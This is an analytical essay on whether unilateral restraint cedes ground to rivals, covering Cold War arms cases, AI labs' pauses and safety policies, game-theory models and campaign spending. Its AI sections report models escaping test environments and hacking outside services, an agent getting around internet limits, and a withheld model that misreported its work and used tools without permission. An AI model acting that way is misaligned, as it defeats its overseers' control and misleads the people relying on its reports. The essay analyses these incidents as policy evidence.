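Congress dropped the airliner mainly because of its cost and noise, not to persuade Britain and France to do the same. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed using restraint to change a rival's behavior, a strategy he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

One side publicly says it intends to reduce tension. It then takes a series of small steps, announcing each in advance and carrying it out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything. It invites the rival to answer with a step of the rival's choosing. The steps should be varied and easy to check. If the rival answers, the next steps can be bigger. If the rival tries to exploit a step, the first side resists on that point and then returns to making offers. It always keeps enough weapons to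 retaliate, so a failed step does little damage.

The method suits a stag hunt, in which a rival would hold back if it trusted the other side to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival that considers only the current round will accept the concession and keep competing. But people who play such games over many rounds often reciprocate. Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory research in 1978 and found that players cooperated more with a partner who announced a conciliatory move and then carried it out.

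Supporters of GRIT often cite Kennedy's speech of June 1963, in which he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The Soviet Union responded with several friendly gestures, and within two months the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests. But they had been negotiating over a test ban for years, so the speech was not the only cause of the treaty.

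### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium followed much of Osgood's advice. In July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the offer repeatedly over the next year and a half.

President Reagan's administration refused to join the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. It said that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones, that the Soviets had just finished a busy series of their own, and that nobody could properly verify a ban. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

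The Americans didn't make up for any of the missing Soviet tests. The Soviet Union went from 27 tests in 1984 to none in 1986, while the American total fell slightly, from about 17 in 1985 to about 14 in 1986. The United States would almost certainly have run much the same programme if Gorbachev had gone on testing.

The Soviet Union lost 18 months of testing, which its military disliked, and then held 23 tests in 1987. It gained some standing abroad and weakened one American objection to a ban, that outsiders could not monitor it. In 1986 it let scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, install seismometers near its main test site, which helped to show that monitoring was possible.

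Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991, and this time the United States followed. Congress imposed a pause in 1992, and both Washington and Moscow signed a full test ban in 1996. The two moratoriums were similar, but the Cold War had ended in between. The work on monitoring probably made the later agreement easier, but it would be an overstatement to say that the first moratorium caused it.

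### The tactical nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, about 2,000 in all. It would also stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, on its ships in normal times. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later, on October 5, Gorbachev matched most of these steps and added a moratorium on nuclear tests.

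These weapons had lost most of their use. Germany had reunified and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so American nuclear shells based in Germany could only have hit countries that were no longer enemies. Bush also badly wanted the Soviet warheads collected, because hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August and the Soviet Union was breaking up with thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered across its republics.

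Bush's offer spared both sides years of waiting for a treaty, but it left them unable to inspect each other. Russia says it carried out most of what Gorbachev and his successor Boris Yeltsin promised, and American officials came to doubt that it had finished. Recent outside estimates put Russia's tactical warheads at well over a thousand and the United States' at around 200.

Of these cases, this is the clearest example of one side's restraint leading the other to hold back, because Gorbachev replied quickly and in detail. But the Soviet military was already pulling warheads out of Eastern Europe and the less stable republics, and would have withdrawn some of them without Bush's offer.

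| | Announced, with an invitation | Series of steps | Could the rival check? | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Announced, with support for a treaty | Toxins added later | Hardly | Joined a treaty and cheated |
| Nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Yes | One step, often extended | Yes | Kept testing |
| Tactical weapons, 1991 | Yes | One large package, then more in 1992 | Hardly | Matched most of it |

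The 1991 withdrawals fit GRIT best, although Osgood wanted to begin with small steps and Bush began with a very big one. Gorbachev's moratorium fits in form, but he repeated a single offer instead of trying others. Nixon's decision fits only loosely.

The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1985 was the easiest of the three acts of restraint to check, yet the United States did not match it. Three cases can't settle much, but here the rival's own interests seem to have mattered more than how well the other side designed its offer. The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing in 1985, whereas Soviet leaders in 1991 had their own reasons to get rid of weapons they might lose control of.

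### Google and Anthropic before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot long before ChatGPT was released. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and a stronger one, LaMDA, in May 2021. Two of the engineers who worked on them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public use the technology. Google refused, citing its standards on safety and fairness, and both men left in 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character.AI.

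Besides safety, a search company had business reasons to hold back a chatbot. The chatbot could hurt the company's reputation by making things up, and it could reduce the advertising revenue that funded the rest of the business by answering questions directly.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had chosen to use the model for safety research rather than release it, under a policy of caution about demonstrating new capabilities. It gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, which was worth far more than anyone knew at the time.

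OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, while Anthropic was keeping Claude private. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* a year later that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot and wanted to release theirs first. So holding Claude back didn't relieve the pressure on OpenAI, which knew or guessed that the model existed but couldn't know how long Anthropic would wait.

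Both companies changed course within months. Google announced its Bard chatbot in February 2023. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in one day after an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a telescope. Anthropic released Claude in March.

Google's lost lead didn't permanently decide the race. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, recalls that the company was unprepared despite what should have been a head start of years. It then recovered, taking the lead by some measures, before falling behind again in 2026. Siegler attributes the later decline to problems such as internal politics and a lack of focus, which suggests that caution wasn't Google's only handicap in 2022 either. Anthropic recovered even better. By September 2026 it was the world's most valuable AI startup, according to the Council on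 Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

Holding back probably delayed the race, but only until one capable competitor was unwilling to wait. If Google had launched LaMDA in 2021, the rush of money and users that followed ChatGPT might have started a year or more earlier. Both companies kept researching the technology behind the products they withheld, so they could catch up quickly once OpenAI released ChatGPT. The main lasting effect was that OpenAI had the best-known chatbot in the world.

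The value of that delay depends on what people did with the time. Anthropic used it to study Claude. Governments and the public couldn't do much, because hardly anyone outside the companies had used these systems.

### Mythos behind closed doors

In April 2026 Anthropic again held back a model, this time publicly. It said Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend.

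Anthropic gave up the income from selling its best model widely, but only until June 9, when it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards. A company that is seven months ahead in an ability can wait two months and still be ahead.

A rival's model soon faced a similar restriction, which the rival had not chosen. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in late June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let the government approve customers one by one. By August, according to Siegler, the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release.

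Anthropic may not have set the pattern. The government may have been responding to what Mythos could do rather than to how Anthropic had handled it, in which case it would have wanted limits on GPT-5.6 anyway. Siegler also lists less flattering explanations for both companies' caution. They may have wanted to shut out smaller competitors or to spend less before going public, or they may have been short of computing power.

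### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI held back after an accident. In July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On August 7, OpenAI also concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability defined as "critical" in its own safety rules.

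OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, announced that the company had halted reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Work on products for customers continued.

OpenAI wrote that the new security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers. A company with a fixed supply of chips would therefore get about a sixth less of that work done, equivalent to losing two months a year. The pause itself took two weeks, so for the work that OpenAI monitors, the permanent safeguard means more lost time than the pause did.

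Anthropic, which in February had dropped its own pledge to pause, did not match OpenAI's pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had argued days earlier that it had no need to slow down, pointing to a 186-page report on its risks and safeguards. Anthropic took this position before OpenAI published the details of its pause, so we can't call the refusal an attempt to exploit the pause.

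OpenAI's customers hardly seem to have noticed the pause. The company launched GPT-6 Astra within weeks, and demand was so high that by September 11 it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in August that the pause would affect later releases rather than the next one, so strong demand in September doesn't show that the pause didn't hurt the company. That demand also supports Siegler's suspicion about computing power, because a company that can't serve all its customers gives up less by training more slowly.

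The next pause began on September 20, after an AI agent that OpenAI was training got around the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, says that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and won't restart the run in which this happened. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again.

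OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). That article and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) both appeared 23 days later, on October 24, so a rival relying on the news would have had trouble matching the length of OpenAI's pause.

The Beijing newspaper also reports that Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. If so, Anthropic was slowing down somewhat after all. But the newspaper attributes both changes to Anthropic's own accidents, in which Claude models escaped from outside companies' test environments. Two competitors that slow down after similar scares can look as if they are following each other.

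### The model OpenAI didn't release

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) quotes the company's explanation in the headline *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

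OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it went without a new flagship for perhaps a month longer than planned. Customers would also have disliked some of these faults, since a business can't easily use an agent that misreports its own work. OpenAI might therefore have lost more by selling the model than by withholding it. The decision is good evidence that a leading developer will give up a launch for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence about whether one would withhold a dangerous model that customers were happy with.

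OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position and argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement OpenAI published in November, calls for safety standards that would apply to every developer. OpenAI has an interest in stressing the harm to its position, since it is asking its rivals to accept the same limits.

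The clearest change was on the stock market. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, while Anthropic filed to sell its own in October. That gave Anthropic earlier access to a very large source of money. But Altman blamed the delay on general alarm about AI, which would have existed without the pauses. Shares in AI companies also fell that week, after the heads of several companies had called for slower development, but an industry-wide fall can't show what one company loses by slowing down alone.

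Altman expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks, but thought keeping people's confidence in American AI companies justified them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Pauses of two weeks and 11 days are too short and too recent to reveal much about market share. Any loss would show up as later model releases, and outsiders don't know when OpenAI would otherwise have released those models.

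### Cheap restraint and famous cases

In each of these cases, the party that held back kept its main source of strength. The United States still had its nuclear arsenal in 1969 and its ordinary airliners in 1971. Gorbachev stopped testing warheads but kept thousands of them, and OpenAI went on selling ChatGPT. None of them left the wider contest, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen to a frontier developer that closed down.

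Rivals mostly carried on as before. The United States didn't increase its testing in response to the Soviet Union's halt, and Boeing's withdrawal didn't lead Britain and France to build more Concordes. The Soviet germ programme did grow after the Americans gave theirs up, though perhaps for other reasons. ChatGPT comes closest to what the ceding-ground argument predicts, because OpenAI took a position that two competitors had left open. But OpenAI acted because it feared their restraint was about to end, not in response to the restraint itself.

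These cases are a biased sample because they are the well-known ones. When one side's restraint stops a race before it starts, there may be nothing to write about, so some of the greatest successes are probably missing. A small company that held back and went bankrupt is just as easy to forget. People who argue about arms control also tend to repeat the examples that help them, such as 1991 for supporters of restraint and Biopreparat for opponents.

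Governments and companies also choose when to hold back, and they are more likely to do it when they have little to lose. The small losses in these cases may therefore be due more to when they held back than to how safe holding back is in general. A fairer test would be to start with a complete list, such as every major weapons programme that a government cancelled over several decades, and then check what its rivals did after each one.

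## Does matching a rival stop the decline?

A competitor that matches its rival keeps its place in the contest without promising restraint that the rival could exploit. The effect on the race depends on whether the competitor matches the rival's speed, restraint or safety standards.

### Building as fast as a rival

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, modelled an arms race as two countries reacting to each other's spending. If countries A and B spend x and y a year on arms, his equations for how fast that spending changes are:

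dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, and a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The terms g and h represent grievances, which would make a country arm even if the other had no weapons.

If ab is greater than kl, cost outweighs reaction and spending settles at a steady level. If kl is greater, each increase provokes a bigger one and, as long as both countries have grievances, spending grows without limit.

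Suppose each country spends $50 billion, a and b are 0.5, and g and h are $10 billion. If k and l are 0.4, each country adds (0.4 × 50) − (0.5 × 50) + 10, or $5 billion, in the first year. Repeating the calculation year by year gives each country's spending in billions of dollars:

| k and l | Start | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reaction) | 50 | 35 | 21 | 20 | 20 |
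| 0.4 | 50 | 55 | 70 | 83 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 65 | 142 | 289 | no limit |

Even in the stable race, matching makes each country spend five times as much as its grievances alone would.

Because the condition depends on k multiplied by l, a country that reacts weakly can keep spending stable even when its rival reacts strongly. If A's reaction is 0.8 and B's is 0.2, spending settles at about $144 billion for A and $78 billion for B. If B's reaction were also 0.8, spending would grow without limit. An AI company could slow a race in the same way, by matching only part of each increase in a rival's spending.

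Strong reactions can also speed up disarmament. Suppose k and l are 0.6 but the countries have goodwill instead of grievances, so g and h are −$10 billion. If both start above $100 billion, their spending still grows without limit. If both start below it, each cut leads to a bigger one until neither spends anything.

Richardson said his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". He compared them with the military spending of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, from 1909 to 1913. The two sides' combined spending grew faster as it got larger, as the runaway case predicts, but he had only four yearly increases to compare. Later tests on other pairs of rivals have given mixed results.

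Cost may restrain AI companies less than it restrains countries, because a better model attracts customers and investors who help pay for the next one, while a missile earns nothing. Matching a rival's speed can also take chips away from safety work, even if the company did not intend to copy the rival's standards.

### When defence looks like a threat

Two countries can end up in such a race even if both only want to be safe. In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that many of the steps a country takes to protect itself make other countries less secure. If country A builds new weapons, country B can't be sure what A intends, so it has to prepare for what those weapons could do. When B arms in response, A takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

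Jervis thought the problem was worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A neighbour has little reason to respond to a fortress, which protects its owner without threatening anyone, but more reason to respond to tanks, which can be used to invade as well as to defend a border.

AI models with hacking skills, like tanks, can be used for defence or attack. They can find flaws in their owner's software so that the owner can fix them, or find flaws in someone else's and break in. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A careful developer therefore has a defensive reason to build models that are better at hacking, but its rivals can see what the models can do more easily than why it built them. A data centre for safety research also looks much like one for training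 a more powerful model.

A developer can make its purpose easier to see. When Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to organisations that would use it to fix their own software, outsiders had some evidence that Anthropic intended it for defence. But they had to trust that the company wasn't using it differently in private.

### Slowing down when a rival does

Matching a rival's restraint gives the rival a reason to hold back. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked game theorists to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. His first tournament had 14 entries, plus a program that moved at random, and each match lasted 200 rounds.

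The winner was tit-for-tat, a very short program from the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its opponent did in the round before. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries. The entrants knew which program had won the first time and could design programs to beat it, but tit-for-tat won again.

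Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, because it never takes advantage first. It won both tournaments because it scored well with many different programs, while aggressive programs often lowered each other's scores.

In the first table of payoffs for AI developers, B gets 3 a round if it is always careful with a tit-for-tat player. If it always rushes, it gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each round after that. Being careful gives B at least as high an expected total as rushing if the chance of another round is always at least 50 percent. But when developers believe the next breakthrough will decide everything, the threat of later retaliation no longer deters them from rushing.

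Tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes. Suppose both developers use it, and A wrongly concludes that B rushed in round 1:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | careful | hasty | careful | hasty | careful |
| B | careful | careful | hasty | careful | hasty |

A punishes B in round 2 for something B didn't do. B copies that move in round 3, while A goes back to being careful because B was careful in round 2. They keep taking turns retaliating, and each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. Another mistake might end the retaliation, or it might leave both rushing every time. If mistakes keep happening at random, however rarely, then over a long enough game the two developers do no better than if they had chosen each move by tossing a coin.

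The usual fix is to ignore some hasty moves. If each developer ignores a third of those it sees, one misreading leads to two hasty moves on average before both are careful again. B still wouldn't gain by always rushing, because it would average about 2.7 a round, less than the 3 it gets from being careful. But if A ignored more than half of B's hasty moves, B would do better to rush every time.

Axelrod's tournaments showed how easily forgiveness can go too far. A program that retaliates only after two offences in a row would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where other programs exploited it and it finished 24th. (At the other extreme, a grim-trigger player never forgives, so one misreading ends cooperation for good.)

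AI companies are likely to misread one another because outsiders learn about pauses late and in little detail. For example, ABC News reported Anthropic's slowdown in November 2026 as a delay in training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Both reports could be right, but to match the slowdown, a rival would have to know exactly what Anthropic had stopped.

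Companies can also disagree about how much restraint is necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls OpenAI's August slowdown a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been more publicly cautious. Anthropic thought its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI can't easily tell whether a rival that doesn't pause considers itself safe enough or is taking advantage.

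Direct talks between rivals would help with both problems. In September 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, although Siddiqui notes that getting them to agree could be hard.

### A standard that follows a rival down

A company can keep a promise to be safer than its rival and still fail to stop safety standards from declining. This is true even though matching a rival's safety standards sounds more responsible than matching its speed, and promising to exceed them sounds more responsible still.

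Suppose safety runs from 0 to 1, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and A starts at 0.9. B wants to be faster than A, so it always settles 0.2 below A's latest level. A's policy is to stay only 0.1 safer than B, because it doesn't want to fall behind. So B begins at 0.7, A moves to 0.8, B moves to 0.6, and so on. The chance of disaster in the table is based on A and B being equally likely to finish first.

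| Round | A's safety | B's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 90% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 95% |

A can truthfully call itself the safer developer in every round, but both developers' precautions fall by 0.1 a round until B has none left.

If either company has a floor, both stop declining. If A refuses to go below 0.7, the decline ends in round 3, and B stays at 0.5 because it only aims to undercut A by 0.2. If B has a floor of 0.5 and A has none, A stops at 0.6.

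### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that sets conditions for relaxing its safeguards to match a careless rival. The framework covers models that could contribute to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "high" level if, for example, it could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. The "critical" level is for dangers of a new kind.

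If another developer releases a high or critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires against that type of danger, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to prove it

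OpenAI says it included the promise to stay more protective "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". But that promise is the same as A's policy in the example, and it doesn't prevent a decline.

The condition about overall risk could limit how far OpenAI lowers its safeguards. However, OpenAI would be measuring any added risk against a level its rival had already raised, so each reduction in safeguards might seem to add little. If the rival then cut its safeguards again, OpenAI could repeat the same reasoning from a worse starting point.

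The case for adjusting is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from B's model, A prevents little by making its own model refuse. The case is much weaker for a model that might act against its developer's wishes. The risk that B's model will escape doesn't make A's model any less likely to escape, and the world is worse off with two such models than with one.

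OpenAI also takes rivals into account without using the clause. When its internal safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. A careless competitor could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without the four conditions applying, because OpenAI attaches them only to a formal change in its requirements.

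*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the whole framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it specifies so little about how much assurance OpenAI needs. If a company never sets how sure it must be that a safeguard works, outsiders will struggle to tell when it has lowered the requirement.

The clause on rivals is probably still in force, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement for the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework by early December. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company announced that it would rewrite the framework, which, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), dates mostly from 2023. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still used the framework to classify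 Astra as its first critical model. Four weeks later the company was still working on a way to codify its newer practices.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's original policy, with its pledge to pause, came closer to setting a fixed floor. As Williams and Freund explain, it paired levels of AI capability with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. (From October 2024 a footnote made an exception. Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.)

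When Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, it described the issue as a collective action problem. The total danger depends on what every developer does, so one company can't make it acceptable by itself. Anthropic feared that pausing alone would cede ground to less careful developers. It also said it couldn't specify in advance which tests and safeguards future models would need, and that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid.

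Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix to version 3.4 (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, adds three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can or until it loses its significant lead |
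| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily delay |

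In the first two rows, "highly capable" requires either that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled and AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test requires the overall pace to accelerate, so AI tools that only make up for a slowdown elsewhere don't meet it.

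No scenario requires a delay when Anthropic has close rivals and at least one is careless, which is the situation people usually mean by a race to the bottom. The first scenario will seldom apply if, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. The second doesn't apply if even one relevant competitor can't make a strong safety argument. If four competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of making one, the chance that all four would is only 41 percent.

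Anthropic can still pause voluntarily in that situation, and has stated this explicitly in its policy since April. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its public risk report must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain how much the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These checks make the decision harder to hide, but they don't set a level of danger at which Anthropic has to stop.

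Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat the change as an excuse to loosen their own commitments, which is essentially the falling-standards example. The decline would begin if just one rival set its standards a little below Anthropic's new ones.

Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the old thresholds could work as tripwires, and that without them danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. A company lowering its standards in small steps to match its rivals would have the same difficulty, because no one step would look like the place to stop.

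### What a matching rule needs

A's policy mainly lacks a minimum standard that stays the same whatever B does. Anthropic has part of one, a promise to keep or improve its present protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. But it says it can't guarantee a level of safety on its own for AI that can automate research. OpenAI may be building another part. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That requirement would be a fixed minimum if the standard for passing stayed the same when a rival ignored it.

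Accurate information matters because an error about a rival affects the next round. Suppose A always thinks B is 0.1 less safe than B really is. When B is at 0.7, A sees 0.6 and sets its own safety at 0.7, believing it is still safer. B then drops to 0.5. Both safety levels now fall by 0.2 a round instead of 0.1, and A breaks its promise to be safer than B without noticing.

Such errors are easy to make, since companies misjudge even their own models. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters. Constantin reports that monitoring is now mandatory for the company's most capable training runs. Companies have far less information about their rivals' models. Anthropic's plan to let outside experts review its risk reports could help, but its policy requires a full review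 only if the public version of a report on a highly capable model omits important information, or if the trust asks for one.

A matching rule should also respond when a rival improves. If B settled only 0.05 below A instead of 0.2, A's promise to stay 0.1 safer than B would raise both their safety levels by 0.05 a round, turning the race to the bottom into a race to the top. This works only if A follows B up as readily as it follows B down.

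OpenAI's clause lets the company lower its requirements after a rival's lapse but doesn't oblige it to raise them after a rival's improvement. In its third scenario, Anthropic promises to try to follow a rival that improves its safeguards, for today's models as well as future ones. But the promise covers only safeguards that would cost Anthropic no more than they cost the rival, and Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model while it adds them. If a rival spent three extra months on testing, Anthropic would have promised to try to follow that example, but not to postpone a release to do so.

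## Should a party match its opponents' political spending?

An election fills one seat however much the two sides spend, and the losing candidate gets nothing, whereas an AI company that finishes second still has a product to sell. Elections are therefore the clearest case of the argument that staying out cedes ground to rivals, and lobbying over a single law comes close. The opponents will certainly keep spending, they want the opposite result, and most of each side's spending only offsets the other's.

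Suppose two groups each spend $10 million on a race and, as in a Tullock contest, each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each has a 50% chance, the same as if both had spent $1 million, but a group that spends nothing while its rival spends is certain to lose.

Spending nothing is less damaging in real elections, because many people vote for the same party whatever they see on television. If each side's loyal voters are worth as much as $30 million of advertising, a side that spends nothing against an opponent's $10 million still wins 43 percent of the time (30 out of 70). How much a party loses by staying out therefore depends on how strongly votes respond to money.

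### Obama's reversal

A super PAC is an American political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. Two court rulings in 2010 made these groups possible. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court stopped the government from restricting independent political spending by companies and unions. A lower court then lifted the limits on donations to groups that spend independently.

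President Barack Obama attacked *Citizens United* in his January 2010 State of the Union speech. In July 2011 his campaign's spokesman promised that neither Obama nor his staff would raise money for super PACs.

Obama's opponents did not share his scruples. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama, defending ‘super PAC’ shift, points to impact on GOP race*, a super PAC supporting Mitt Romney raised $30.2 million in 2011, and the Republican group American Crossroads and its nonprofit arm raised $51 million. Priorities USA, which supported Obama, and its nonprofit arm raised $6.7 million, about a twelfth of the Republican groups' combined total.

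On February 6, 2012, the Obama campaign reversed course and said senior officials would speak at the super PAC's fundraisers. Its manager, Jim Messina, wrote that the campaign couldn't accept two sets of rules under which Democrats "unilaterally disarm" (Bowers, 2012, *Obama campaign says officials will now appear at super PAC fundraisers*). The officials wouldn't ask for money or appear for the nonprofit arm, which kept its donors secret, and Obama himself would stay away. He still wanted full disclosure and limits on spending, by constitutional amendment if necessary. Bowers saw no real difference between speaking at a fundraiser and fundraising, and rated the change a "Full Flop".

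Describing a refusal to use a super PAC as disarmament exaggerated Obama's weakness in 2012, since his own campaign was raising more than any Republican candidate's. He won in November, but nobody can tell whether the super PAC made the difference. The constitutional amendment he had supported to limit political spending was never adopted. Matching the Republicans let his side compete in outside spending, but it brought limits no closer and left both parties with something to lose if super PACs were abolished.

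### What does the money buy?

*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) covers more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. One of its methods compares neighbouring counties in different television markets, which see different numbers of ads. An advantage of 100 airings adds about 0.02 percentage points to a candidate's vote share in a presidential race, 0.04 to 0.06 points in a Senate race and about 0.35 points in a race for state treasurer. The effect is larger in Senate and treasurer races because voters know less about those candidates.

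In the last two months of a Senate race, each side airs about 1,700 ads in the average county's market. By the numbers above, a side that aired none would lose roughly 0.7 to 1 percentage point of the vote, if the effect stays proportional. That would decide only a close race. But Sides and colleagues point out that neither side has much reason to stop, since the two sides' ads usually cancel each other out.

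*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 field experiments and adds nine new ones. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in a general election is zero. The new experiments tested personal contact, such as canvassing, so they don't rule out a small effect from television.

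Primaries are different because voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates. *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections* (Bird and Peress, 2025) used surveys of more than 800,000 people and found that ads helped the candidates who ran them. Attack ads hurt targets who were high in the polls but usually helped those who were low, apparently by making them look like serious contenders.

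Effects on policy are harder to measure. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Rich groups often faced other rich groups, and the most common result was no change. Donations do seem to help people get meetings. In a 2016 experiment by Kalla and Broockman, senior congressional officials were three to four times as likely to attend a meeting when they knew the participants were donors.

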